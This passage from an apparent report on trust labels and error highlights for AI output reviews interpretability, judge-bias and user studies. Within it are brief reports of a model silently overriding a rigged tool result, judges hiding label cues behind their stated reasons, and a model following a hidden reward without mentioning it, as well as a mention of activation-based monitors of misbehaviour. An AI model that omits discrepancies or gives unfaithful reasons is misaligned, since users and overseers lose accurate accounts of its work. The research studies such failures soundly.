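If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. To keep the texts readable, the team first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that produced the activations. Without this step, some early systems produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

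Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the method to investigate models, but one of their cases closely resembles those a trust label would cover. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A template showing "Tool: 492. Output: 491" would be enough to alert the user.

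The translated activations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer, 491, before using the tool and then reported its own result. A separate analysis of the network supported this account. The translation also referred to deception at the token where Claude gave the answer. Because nothing similar appeared at earlier tokens, the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A display that showed users the raw translation could easily have misled them.

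The main weakness is that training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. The texts often contained false claims about what the model had read, and further training didn't make these less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the system named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. In the clinic example, "a doubtful date" would therefore deserve more trust than "the source gives 2011", but the editor needs the year.

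The method is also slow because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Covering every word of the clinic sentence would take thousands of tokens, so a practical system might translate only the highlighted words.

One experiment provides some evidence that the texts reflect what drives the model. When Claude was about to finish a couplet, the translation indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the translation to mouse-related ones, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time. The result supports the translation as a whole but not each sentence in it, because the researchers changed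 all the rabbit-related words together.

Other tools have different trade-offs. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, so a developer could ask whether a particular date has support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this type of tool and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. They also found its invented details harder to recognize, because the question suggests a plausible answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which picks out individual concepts in the model's intermediate layers. It leaves less room for invented detail, but someone still has to interpret the list of concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary.

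According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The monitors are meant to catch misbehavior by the model, not to tell a user why a date is doubtful.

### Checking the facts

The most basic test of a reason is whether its statements are true. A program can confirm that a quoted phrase appears in the source. For the reason "The source gives 2011", it must also confirm that 2011 is the year the clinic opened. "Nothing in the source compares the clinic with others" is harder to check because someone has to read the whole source.

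A true statement may not justify the flag. "The source gives the number of beds as 40" may be correct, but it is no reason to distrust a summary that also gives 40. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the statement is true and whether it would make the output faulty. GLIDER's annotators judged the reasoning as a whole, so their 91.8% figure doesn't separate the two checks.

An accurate reason can still be unfaithful, so the remaining tests look at how the detector behaves.

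### Predicting the verdict on altered text

If a reason describes what determines a detector's verdict, it should help people predict the verdict when the text changes. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

Suppose the output is just "The clinic opened in 2012 with 40 beds", the label is "low trust", and the stated reason is "The source gives 2011". (Using an output with only one fault matters, because if the "largest" claim were still there, correcting the year should not change the label.) Imagine that the detector in fact flags any sentence containing a year:

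| Change | Label expected from the reason | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|
| "2012" in the output becomes "2011" | High trust | Low trust |
| "2012" in the output becomes "2013" | Low trust | Low trust |
| "2011" in the source becomes "2012" | High trust | Low trust |
| "in 2012" disappears from the output | High trust | High trust |

The reason predicts only two of the four labels. Changing the source is an especially clean test because the output stays the same, so awkward grammar can't explain the result.

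The useful figure is how much better people predict the verdicts with the reason than without it. Someone who always guessed "low trust" would get three of these four right without reading any reason. With a good detector, a person who can see the source may also predict most verdicts without help. Vague reasons need attention too, because one like "The summary contains inaccuracies" predicts so little that it is hard to prove wrong.

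Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar tests to see whether their translations contained useful information about the model. Results improved during training, sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The team notes that a language model given the full input would probably also do well on these tests. The results therefore show that training improved the translations, but not that the predictions require them.

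### Planting a cue

Researchers can also add irrelevant information that might sway a judge, then check whether the written reason mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had judge models choose between two responses, each labeled with a source (human, language model or unknown) or a date (1950 or 2025). It then swapped the labels, which should not have changed the choice because the responses stayed the same.

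The test has two measures:

Verdict shift rate = choices that change after the swap / all pairs

Cue acknowledgment rate = reasons that give the label as grounds for the choice / all reasons

If 20 of 100 choices change, the shift rate is 20%. If no reason mentions the labels, the acknowledgment rate is 0%, and some of those reasons must have left out what decided the choice. Judges can also change their choices by chance, so a fair test repeats some comparisons without swapping anything.

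On both datasets and across judge models, the judges favored responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950. They also favored responses labeled as human over those labeled as coming from a language model, and both over responses of unknown origin. The judges never acknowledged the labels in their written justifications, so someone reading only those would have concluded that they had compared the content.

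*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures, with 100 comparisons for each dataset and type of cue. Its judges give a short reason after their choice, so the reason cannot affect the choice. According to the paper, a faithful judge should have a low shift rate and acknowledge the cue where relevant. The acknowledgment rate is most informative for pairs where the choice changed, since a judge that ignored the label has no need to mention it.

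The same test works on a detector that scores one output at a time. A developer could add "Reviewed by the clinic's director" above the summary and change nothing else. With a threshold of 0.5, the label would change to "high trust" if the fault score fell from 0.8 to 0.4. A stated reason that covered only the accuracy of the bed count would then be unfaithful, even if it were true.

Stronger models can also leave out a cue that influenced their answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear when the researchers translated Claude's activations into text. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and used the difference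 to adjust the activations, Claude gave odd numbers more often. Claude was answering a request rather than judging an output, and the team found its behavior on this prompt brittle. Still, the experiment shows that a model's activations can contain evidence of an influence that its written answer omits.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studies judges that rank summaries, and uses the term "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of reasons that sound plausible but are unfaithful. It starts from a formal definition of a faithful explanation:

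Pr(ranking | relevant features, explanation) = Pr(ranking | relevant features)

The explanation should not help someone predict the ranking if they already know the features of the texts that determine it. This condition is not sufficient, because a blank explanation would also meet it. For practical testing, the paper proposes cue invariance, which means that changing an irrelevant cue should not change the ranking or the measurable properties of the explanation.

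A judge can pass that test and still give unfaithful reasons. Suppose it ranks summaries by length but always writes about their accuracy. Changing the stated author or date would affect neither the ranking nor the explanation. The padding test would expose the judge, but only if the developer thought to try it. The cues worth planting are therefore the shortcuts a detector most likely learned from its training data, such as length, the presence of a date or a confident tone.

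## Setting thresholds and designing the display

A developer has to decide how high a detector's score must be to lower the trust label or trigger a highlight. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for one detail can be far too high for a long output, because the detector could wrongly flag any of its many details.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose an output has 30 checkable details, such as names, dates and figures, and all of them are correct. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct details, each independently of the others, the chance that it flags none of the 30 is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. If one flagged detail is enough to lower the label, the system will lower it on 96% of such outputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, it will still lower the label on 26%. To reduce that to 5%, the detector could flag no more than about one correct detail in 600.

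False alarms also make the highlights less reliable. If 3 of the 30 details are wrong and the detector catches 80% of wrong details, it will flag on average 2.4 wrong details and 2.7 of the 27 sound ones, so only 47% of the highlights will mark actual errors. These rates are realistic, though slightly better than those of Obeso and colleagues' best probe on long answers.

In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups, which leaves more of the correct outputs free of flags. For example, a detector prone to flagging dates may flag every date in a timeline and nothing in an output without dates. If a detector flagged either every detail in an output or none, a 10% false alarm rate would mark down only 10% of correct outputs. The actual share of correct outputs marked down usually lies somewhere between 10% and 96%, so a developer has to measure it on whole outputs.

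### Separate thresholds for the label and the highlights

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Two settings of the same imaginary detector might compare like this on outputs with 30 details:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sound details flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong details flagged | 80% | 40% |
| Highlights that are right, if 3 details are wrong | 47% | 82% |
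| Fully correct outputs marked down | 96% | 26% |
| Outputs with 3 wrong details marked down | Over 99% | 84% |

The looser threshold would label nearly every output "low trust", which would make the label useless, but the stricter one would miss most of the errors if used for the highlights. A sensible compromise is to use the looser threshold for highlights and the stricter one for the label. A false label does more harm than a false highlight because it casts doubt on the whole output instead of prompting one unnecessary check.

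The developer could instead use the looser threshold for both, but lower the label only if the detector flags several details. With a minimum of four flags, the label would catch 83% of the outputs with three errors, about as many as before. But it would also mark down 35% of the correct ones, so four weak flags are worse evidence here than one strong flag.

Even the stricter label needs careful reading. If 80% of outputs are fully correct and the rest have three errors each, 45% of the outputs labeled "low trust" will contain errors, compared with 5% of those labeled "high trust".

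### Calibrating on local data

If the scores are calibrated, a developer can set the threshold for highlights by comparing costs:

threshold = cost of checking a detail / cost of missing an error

If checking a detail takes one minute and a missed error wastes ten, every detail with more than a 10% chance of being wrong is worth highlighting. For a legal filing, where a missed error might waste 200 minutes, the threshold would be 0.5%.

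Scores that are calibrated on one collection of text may be very inaccurate on another. Suppose a detector is calibrated on text in which 20% of details are wrong, but only 5% are wrong in the output of the developer's system. In the calibration text, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a detail is wrong. The overall odds of an error are about a fifth as high in the developer's system (0.053 instead of 0.25), so the odds for this detail fall from 4 to 0.84, which is a probability of 0.46. This adjustment assumes that errors in the new text are rarer but otherwise look the same.

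It is safer to base a threshold on measurements. A developer can take a sample of outputs from the system's actual use and compare the detector's scores with how often the details were wrong. People have to check every detail in the sample, including those the detector did not flag, to find the errors it missed. Small samples leave the error rates uncertain. Even if the detector flags none of 300 correct details, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

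A score can also be right on average only because opposite errors cancel out. If half of the details with a score of 0.3 are dates, 10% of them wrong, and the other half are names, 50% of them wrong, the score looks perfectly calibrated but is too high for dates and too low for names. Developers therefore need to check the main kinds of detail and task separately, and to repeat the checks when the model changes.

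### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing a threshold that keeps a particular error rate below a chosen limit. For example, a developer could use it to mark down at most 10% of fully correct outputs.

1. Reviewers find 99 fully correct outputs.
2. For each one, the developer records the highest fault score of any detail.
3. The developer sorts these 99 scores and sets the threshold at the 90th from the bottom.

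A new correct output is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in this ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance of a false "low trust" is at most 10%. With n outputs and a target rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method uses one score per output, so false alarms that come in groups within an output don't affect this limit. The scores don't have to be calibrated.

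A developer can also limit the errors that remain after the system removes doubtful text. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) points to conformal factuality, a method proposed by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) that makes an output less and less specific until it is correct with high probability. In a simple version, reviewers check 99 typical outputs, and the developer records the lowest fault score of any wrong claim in each, then ranks the outputs by that score. Outputs without errors rank highest. The developer takes the tenth-lowest score and has the system remove every claim that scores at least that high. At most 10% of new outputs will still contain an error.

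The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but the user loses more text. If some errors get very low fault scores, the threshold has to be very low too, and the system will delete most of the output.

The 10% is also an average. If a fifth of the questions are medical, the failure rate could be 42% on those and 2% on the rest. The guarantee no longer holds if the new outputs differ systematically from the sample, for instance because the developer switched models. The guarantee also doesn't mean that any given highlight is 90% likely to be right. A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the average share of wrong details that the highlights miss. Guaranteeing the share of highlights that are right is harder because that share can rise or fall as the threshold rises.

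### When the label and the highlights disagree

When the trust label and the highlights have separate thresholds, they will often disagree. At the two settings in the table, 70% of fully correct outputs would get both "high trust" and at least one highlight. A user could easily take this for a malfunction. More specific wording would help, such as "No serious doubts, but check two details" instead of "high trust".

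An output can also deserve a "low trust" label when no passage is highlighted. If each of 30 details has a 5% chance of being wrong, none reaches a highlighting threshold of 10%, but if the errors are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one detail is wrong. A label without highlights would also suit an output that leaves out something important. In both cases, the system could report a suspected problem that it can't locate. Highlighting the highest-scoring words anyway would mislead the user, since a detector may locate errors no better than chance, as Chen and colleagues found with medical statements.

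If the label and the highlights come from different detectors, one detector may compare the output with a document while the other estimates whether the output is true. The display should then identify both checks, for example "Matches the document, but the year may be wrong".

### Coloring every phrase or only the doubtful ones

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested six designs in two experiments with a total of 208 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, a partly wrong answer, and a source they were to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the answer described Beyoncé's films, and about half of it was wrong. The second used an answer about either medicine or human resources.

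The designs colored all the text on a scale from red to green, colored only the text with low scores, or attached a number to each part. (Here a high score meant that the source supported the text.) Each design came in one version for phrases and another for single terms. Participants rated their trust in the system and how easy it was to check the answer, both from 1 to 7:

| Design | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Ease, experiment 1 | Ease, experiment 2 |
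|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| All phrases colored | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Doubtful phrases colored | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| All terms colored | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Doubtful terms colored | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Participants most liked the version with all phrases colored. In the second experiment, its average rank among the seven displays was 2.56, compared with 5.14 for plain text. The evidence that coloring all phrases makes checking easier is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that it does, but in the second experiment the difference from plain text was small enough to be due to chance.

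Coloring single terms seemed to help in the first experiment but not in the second, where two of the three term designs scored significantly worse than plain text. The likely reason is clutter, since the first answer had 10 marked terms and the later ones had 17 and 39.

Nearly every design raised trust, which may not be good when the answers contain so many errors. Do and colleagues argue that the colors helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. People who had overlooked the errors trusted the system less after seeing the colors, while people who had noticed the errors trusted it more. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had initially rated the answer as accurate. Extreme first ratings also tend to move toward the average when people rate again. And because people always saw the plain text first, the order could explain some of the change.

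Like most research on these displays, the experiments measured ratings, not whether people made correct decisions. The scores were also better than a real detector's, because the researchers wrote them by hand for the first experiment and computed them for the second by comparing the answer with a correct version. The experiments therefore could not reveal a drawback of coloring everything, which is that errors a real detector misses appear in green. At 80% recall, one wrong detail in five would appear that way. If the display colors only doubtful text, missed errors stay uncolored and at least don't look approved.

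*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier paper that reports the first of the two experiments, so its results are not independent support. It also describes a test in which the same people saw numbered references or highlighted passages in the source. Trust rose from 2.63 to 3.40 with the references and to 3.23 with the passages. Ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81 with either, although both were meant to make checking easier. Participants said the markings overwhelmed and distracted them. They also saw these designs last, so fatigue may have played a part.

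### Marking, removing or blurring doubtful text

If the system already suspects that a statement is wrong, it could simply leave it out. Do and Geyer tested this idea with 148 IBM employees, who each read four short biographies of obscure people. ChatGPT had written the texts, and about 43% of the facts in them were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could consult Wikipedia. Each participant saw only one of five displays, which the clinic sentence illustrates here:

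| Display | Example | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The clinic opened in 2012 with 40 beds. | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful text highlighted | The clinic opened in **2012** with 40 beds. | 3.23 | 66% |
| Sound text highlighted | **The clinic opened** in 2012 **with 40 beds**. | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful text removed | The clinic opened [..] with 40 beds. | 3.87 | 86% |
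| Doubtful text made vague | The clinic opened in the early 2010s with 40 beds. | 3.87 | 90% |

People made significantly more correct judgments with removed or vague text than with highlighted errors. Highlighting errors appeared to make judgments worse than plain text did, but this and the other differences from plain text could be due to chance. Trust was significantly higher with removed or vague text than with any other display.

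The comparison favored hiding because the system being tested never made a mistake. Human annotators had identified the wrong facts, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand, so the texts in those two groups contained no known errors. With the looser threshold described earlier, a real system would remove 2.7 sound details along with 2.4 wrong ones, and leave an average of 0.6 errors in a text that looks clean. The user would have no way to tell which deletions were mistakes.

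Participants didn't rate the shortened texts as significantly less complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people described. Someone who knew the clinic would be more likely to notice that the year was missing. As a compromise, Do and Geyer suggest showing the hidden text when the user moves the mouse over the answer.

The vague version is appealing for the clinic summary because "the early 2010s" is true whether the clinic opened in 2011 or 2012. But it wouldn't help someone who needs the exact year much, and Do and Geyer warn against being very vague where precision matters, as in medical research.

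### Details at once or on request

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, numbers beside single terms made the text hard to read. A display can avoid this by showing a short summary first and the evidence only when the user asks for it.

In *HILL*, Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) built such a display for ChatGPT. It shows a score out of 100 and highlights suspected errors, and buttons open panels with explanations and sources. Nine people who tried prototypes beforehand preferred sources that unfolded on the page to sources in a pop-up window. Percentages and colored ratings of high, medium or low did about equally well, while the same ratings without color did much worse. Some participants mistook underlined doubtful passages for links.

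HILL also shows that an answer can get a high score despite several highlighted errors. The number of suspected errors determines only 30% of the score, and half comes from ChatGPT's grade for its own answer, so an answer with four highlighted errors can still score 70. On 128 test questions, the score barely distinguished correct answers, which averaged 83.8, from wrong ones, which averaged 82.4. The highlights did better, though not well, appearing in 24 of the 38 wrong answers and 28 of the 90 correct ones.

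In a survey of 17 people, users nevertheless rated HILL's validity 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for ChatGPT. They were also less critical of statements that HILL presented as facts, even though both systems used the same model, GPT-3.5, to write answers. Leiser and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase over-reliance when HILL misses an error. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably check itself better, but users could still trust a display more than its detector's accuracy justifies.

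RELIC lets users explore whether a model's answers agree with one another. Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023), in *RELIC*, first watched five people compare repeated answers by hand. The participants generated no more than five answers per question and found them hard to compare. They also applied different standards:

- Two accepted a claim to some extent if more answers supported it than contradicted it.
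- One rejected any claim that another answer contradicted, but didn't mind if some answers left it out.
- One rejected claims that appeared only occasionally, even without a contradiction.

No single threshold would satisfy all the participants. One said that doubt about a key fact, such as a person's profession, would make them distrust the whole text. A developer could allow for this by giving central facts more weight in the label.

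RELIC breaks an answer into claims and shows how consistent each one is with the other answers. If the user selects "footballer", the program writes a question such as "What is Rodrigo's profession?" and finds what the other answers give instead. The user can read the sentences behind each alternative, or edit the text and see whether the new version agrees better with the other answers. In a study with ten people, participants often looked for evidence in the other answers and tried edits. Cheng and colleagues took this and the participants' feedback as evidence that the system is useful. The study is good evidence that people will use the details, but the sample is small. Users would need to know that several answers can agree and still be wrong.

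A display can also rank its highlights, as a system called U-Lens does, so that the user can start with the most important ones.

### What users make of a confidence rating

People may not agree on what a percentage in a trust label measures. Warren and colleagues showed mock-ups of confidence ratings to eight regular users of AI tools in the US, all under 30. Some took a rating such as "85% confident" as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

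A label of "85%" could mean that an answer has an 85% chance of being entirely correct, or that 85% of its details are correct. If the answer has 30 details, the first meaning implies that 15% of such answers would contain any errors, while the second implies that this answer contains four or five. A display could prevent the confusion by stating the finding in full, as in "We found support for 26 of 30 details".

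Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low", especially for health questions, though some found percentages vague because nothing explained how the system had calculated them. High confidence in a wrong answer would badly damage interviewees' trust, but they could forgive low confidence in a correct one. They also wanted sources next to the claims they support, preferably with the relevant passage quoted, though one admitted they probably wouldn't check a source when in a hurry.

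The team then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly. About 81% had come across false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Nearly 95% checked some answers but not all, while 39 people never checked and 14 always did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources, and rarely asked a chatbot how confident it was. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure, compared with 59% for everyday information.

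The final study was an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Below it was one of these cues, or none:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
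- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with confident or cautious wording in the answer itself

Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence cue averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence cue averaged 3.62. That gap is as large as the one between right answers (3.78) and wrong answers (3.63). The cue had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so wrong answers also looked more accurate with a high-confidence cue than with a low-confidence one. This comparison doesn't show whether the high-confidence cues raised the ratings or the low-confidence cues lowered them. Accuracy ratings didn't differ significantly between types of cue, or between any type and no cue.

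Before learning whether the answer was right, participants trusted the chatbot more with labels of high or low confidence than with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Once they learned, trust among those who had seen a confidence cue rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of cue no longer made a significant difference, but the confidence level did. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence cues and 0.41 after low-confidence ones.

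Warren and colleagues conclude that it may be better to err on the side of low confidence. But users have little reason to heed a label that gives low confidence to most correct answers.

Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate overall, but the effect of confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics. That result doesn't support the team's further suggestion that confidence cues work less well for medical questions. The experiment was also limited because participants looked at one static image and didn't have to act on it, and none of the displays highlighted particular words.

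### General warnings

The simplest alternative is to show the same warning with every answer, which requires no detector. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had 419 people rate the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. A third of the answers were correct, a third had subtle errors and a third had glaring ones. About half the participants saw a line with each answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

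| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle errors | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Glaring errors | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning did not show which answers were wrong, so it presumably helped by making people read more critically. It might help less with ordinary hallucinations, because the researchers had ChatGPT invent these errors on purpose. Some were glaring, such as a claim that the color of the sun is a secret guarded by space agencies.

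The effect could also fade with familiarity. The median participant finished the experiment in about 16 minutes, but regular users see such warnings every day. When Leiser and colleagues tested a general disclaimer in their prototypes, seven of nine participants said it served no purpose.

### What products show now

Google's Gemini chatbot has offered one of the closest commercial equivalents to the displays in these studies. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, the user clicks a button below a response, and the program searches Google for related content. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* reports that some statements then turn green, some turn orange, and the rest stay unmarked.

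A green highlight means the search found content that is probably similar to the statement, but this doesn't prove the statement true. The link beside it may not be the source Gemini used. The feature may not have checked unmarked text, because it skips some content, such as code and certain tables.

It is unclear whether Google still offers this feature. A video tutorial from May 2026, *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), demonstrates it, but a later version of Google's help page is titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, with no mention of double-checking. Gemini also shows general disclaimers, according to Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*.

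In its search engine, Google has concentrated on sources. Android Authority's *Google adds more deep-dive potential to Search topics in AI Overviews* (2026) describes five additions to the AI-written summaries above search results, including links within the text and previews of the linked sites. These make it easier to check a statement, but none of the five additions identifies the statements that most need checking.

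## What highlights do to people's judgment

Many display experiments ask people how much they like or trust a highlighted answer. To find out whether highlights improve judgment, researchers also have to measure how often people accept correct output and how often they accept incorrect output, because a display that only makes people more cautious will lower both rates.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

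When someone gives the same answer as a model, they may have relied on it or reached that answer alone. A two-stage experiment distinguishes these possibilities. Participants answer a question by themselves, see the model's output, and then answer again. The researchers analyze only the cases in which the first answer differed from the model's, so participants had to either change their answer or keep it.

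Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted three measures from earlier research on AI advice:

Rate of following right advice = right advice followed / all right advice

Rate of resisting wrong advice = wrong advice resisted / all wrong advice

Appropriate reliance ratio = rate of following right advice / rate of following wrong advice

A ratio of 1 means people follow the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. A higher ratio means they follow it more often when it is right.

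Suppose people receive 100 right and 100 wrong pieces of advice, all of which conflict with their first answers:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed | 50 | 40 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 70 + 50 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Correct decisions if 90% of advice is right | 68% | 60% |

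The highlights improve the ratio of right to wrong advice that people follow, but not the number of correct decisions. If 90% of the advice is right, the highlights lower the share of correct decisions from 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68% to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 60%. The ratio can be even more misleading when people reject nearly everything. Someone who gets 100 pieces of right advice and 100 of wrong advice, and follows 10 of the right and 2 of the wrong, has a ratio of 5 but makes only 108 correct decisions out of 200.

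Whether the extra caution is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Among 1,000 pieces of advice, 900 of them right, people shown these highlights would reject 90 more of the right ones and accept 10 fewer of the wrong ones. The caution is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong piece of advice is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

A correct decision here means only that the person was right to follow or reject the advice. A person who rejects wrong advice may still give a wrong answer of their own.

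### Coloring words by their probability

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people online. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which the researchers had prepared in correct and incorrect versions, and answered again.

One group saw the advice as plain text. For another, the researchers colored words red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was between 37% and 61%. A third group saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The results for the law-test questions were as follows:

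| | Plain advice | Highlighted words | Disclaimer | Unstated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following right advice | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Resisting wrong advice | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.54 |

Highlights made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, but both this drop and the improvement in the ratio could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly, and it did not do so on the estimation questions.

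The experiment produced only about 170 usable law-test decisions per group, so it could easily have missed a real drop in how often people followed right advice. If the observed drop from 0.66 to 0.52 is real, and 90% of the conflicting advice is right, highlights would cut the share of correct decisions from 64% to 53%.

For the jars, people could follow the advice partway. The researchers measured this as the weight of advice:

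weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Whether this counts as following the advice depends on the cutoff, so the researchers used three cutoffs. Advice counts as right if it would have improved the person's estimate.

| Weight that counts as following | Following right advice, plain / highlighted | Resisting wrong advice, plain / highlighted | Ratio, plain / highlighted |
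|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.15 / 0.23 | 1.07 / 1.20 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.42 | 1.32 / 1.37 |
| Above 0.99 | 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 1.45 / 1.34 |

The only significant change was the drop from 0.47 to 0.30. People with highlights still moved toward good advice, but fewer adopted it outright.

People also disliked the highlights. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate, less helpful and less of a boost to their confidence than plain advice, and it was the only version to score significantly lower on all three. They also took longer to use it. On the law-test questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

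Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, also colored words by probability, but their highlights made people agree with the model more. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them correct. Participants could follow links and search the web before deciding. They agreed with the model 73% of the time when its improbable words were colored, compared with 67% for plain text.

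With the colored words, participants agreed with the model more often both when it was right (89%, up from 83%) and when it was wrong (57%, up from 52%). (A table in the paper gives the second increase as 47% to 58%.) Participants' own accuracy was 65% with the colored words and 66% without. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer, which resembles a trust label, didn't significantly change agreement or accuracy, and neither did a diagram that scored each step of the argument. However, people who saw the diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for plain text.

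Neither experiment explains why the same kind of highlight had opposite effects. People in the law-test experiment had already committed to an answer, so a red word gave them a reason to keep it. The medical participants gave no answer beforehand and may have had little basis for one. A few red words in a medical explanation may also have made the uncolored words seem reliable.

### Highlighting what people will need to change

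In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that a low probability is often a poor guide to errors in computer code. They gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with the improbable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit. These were the tokens that at least four of six people had changed when correcting the code beforehand.

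Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total, but in different places. Improbable tokens often came at the start of a new step or where the model had to choose a name, since many continuations would have worked there. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, the improbable tokens included "class", "if" and "return", all of which were correct. The edit-based method highlighted only a stray "0", and deleting it was enough for the code to pass the tests.

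| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

With edit-based highlights, programmers were significantly faster than with highlights on improbable tokens, and added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlights on improbable tokens brought no clear benefit on any measure.

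Programmers would have made some of the edits anyway, because the edit-based method picks tokens that people tend to change. But they left those tokens unchanged 35% of the time with highlights and 54% of the time without, so the highlights did direct their attention. They left improbable tokens unchanged 74% of the time with highlights and 77% without.

These highlights were a best case because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. It would also miss the kinds of errors that the programmers it learned from overlooked, because those errors would not count as likely edits.

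### When people can check the highlighted text

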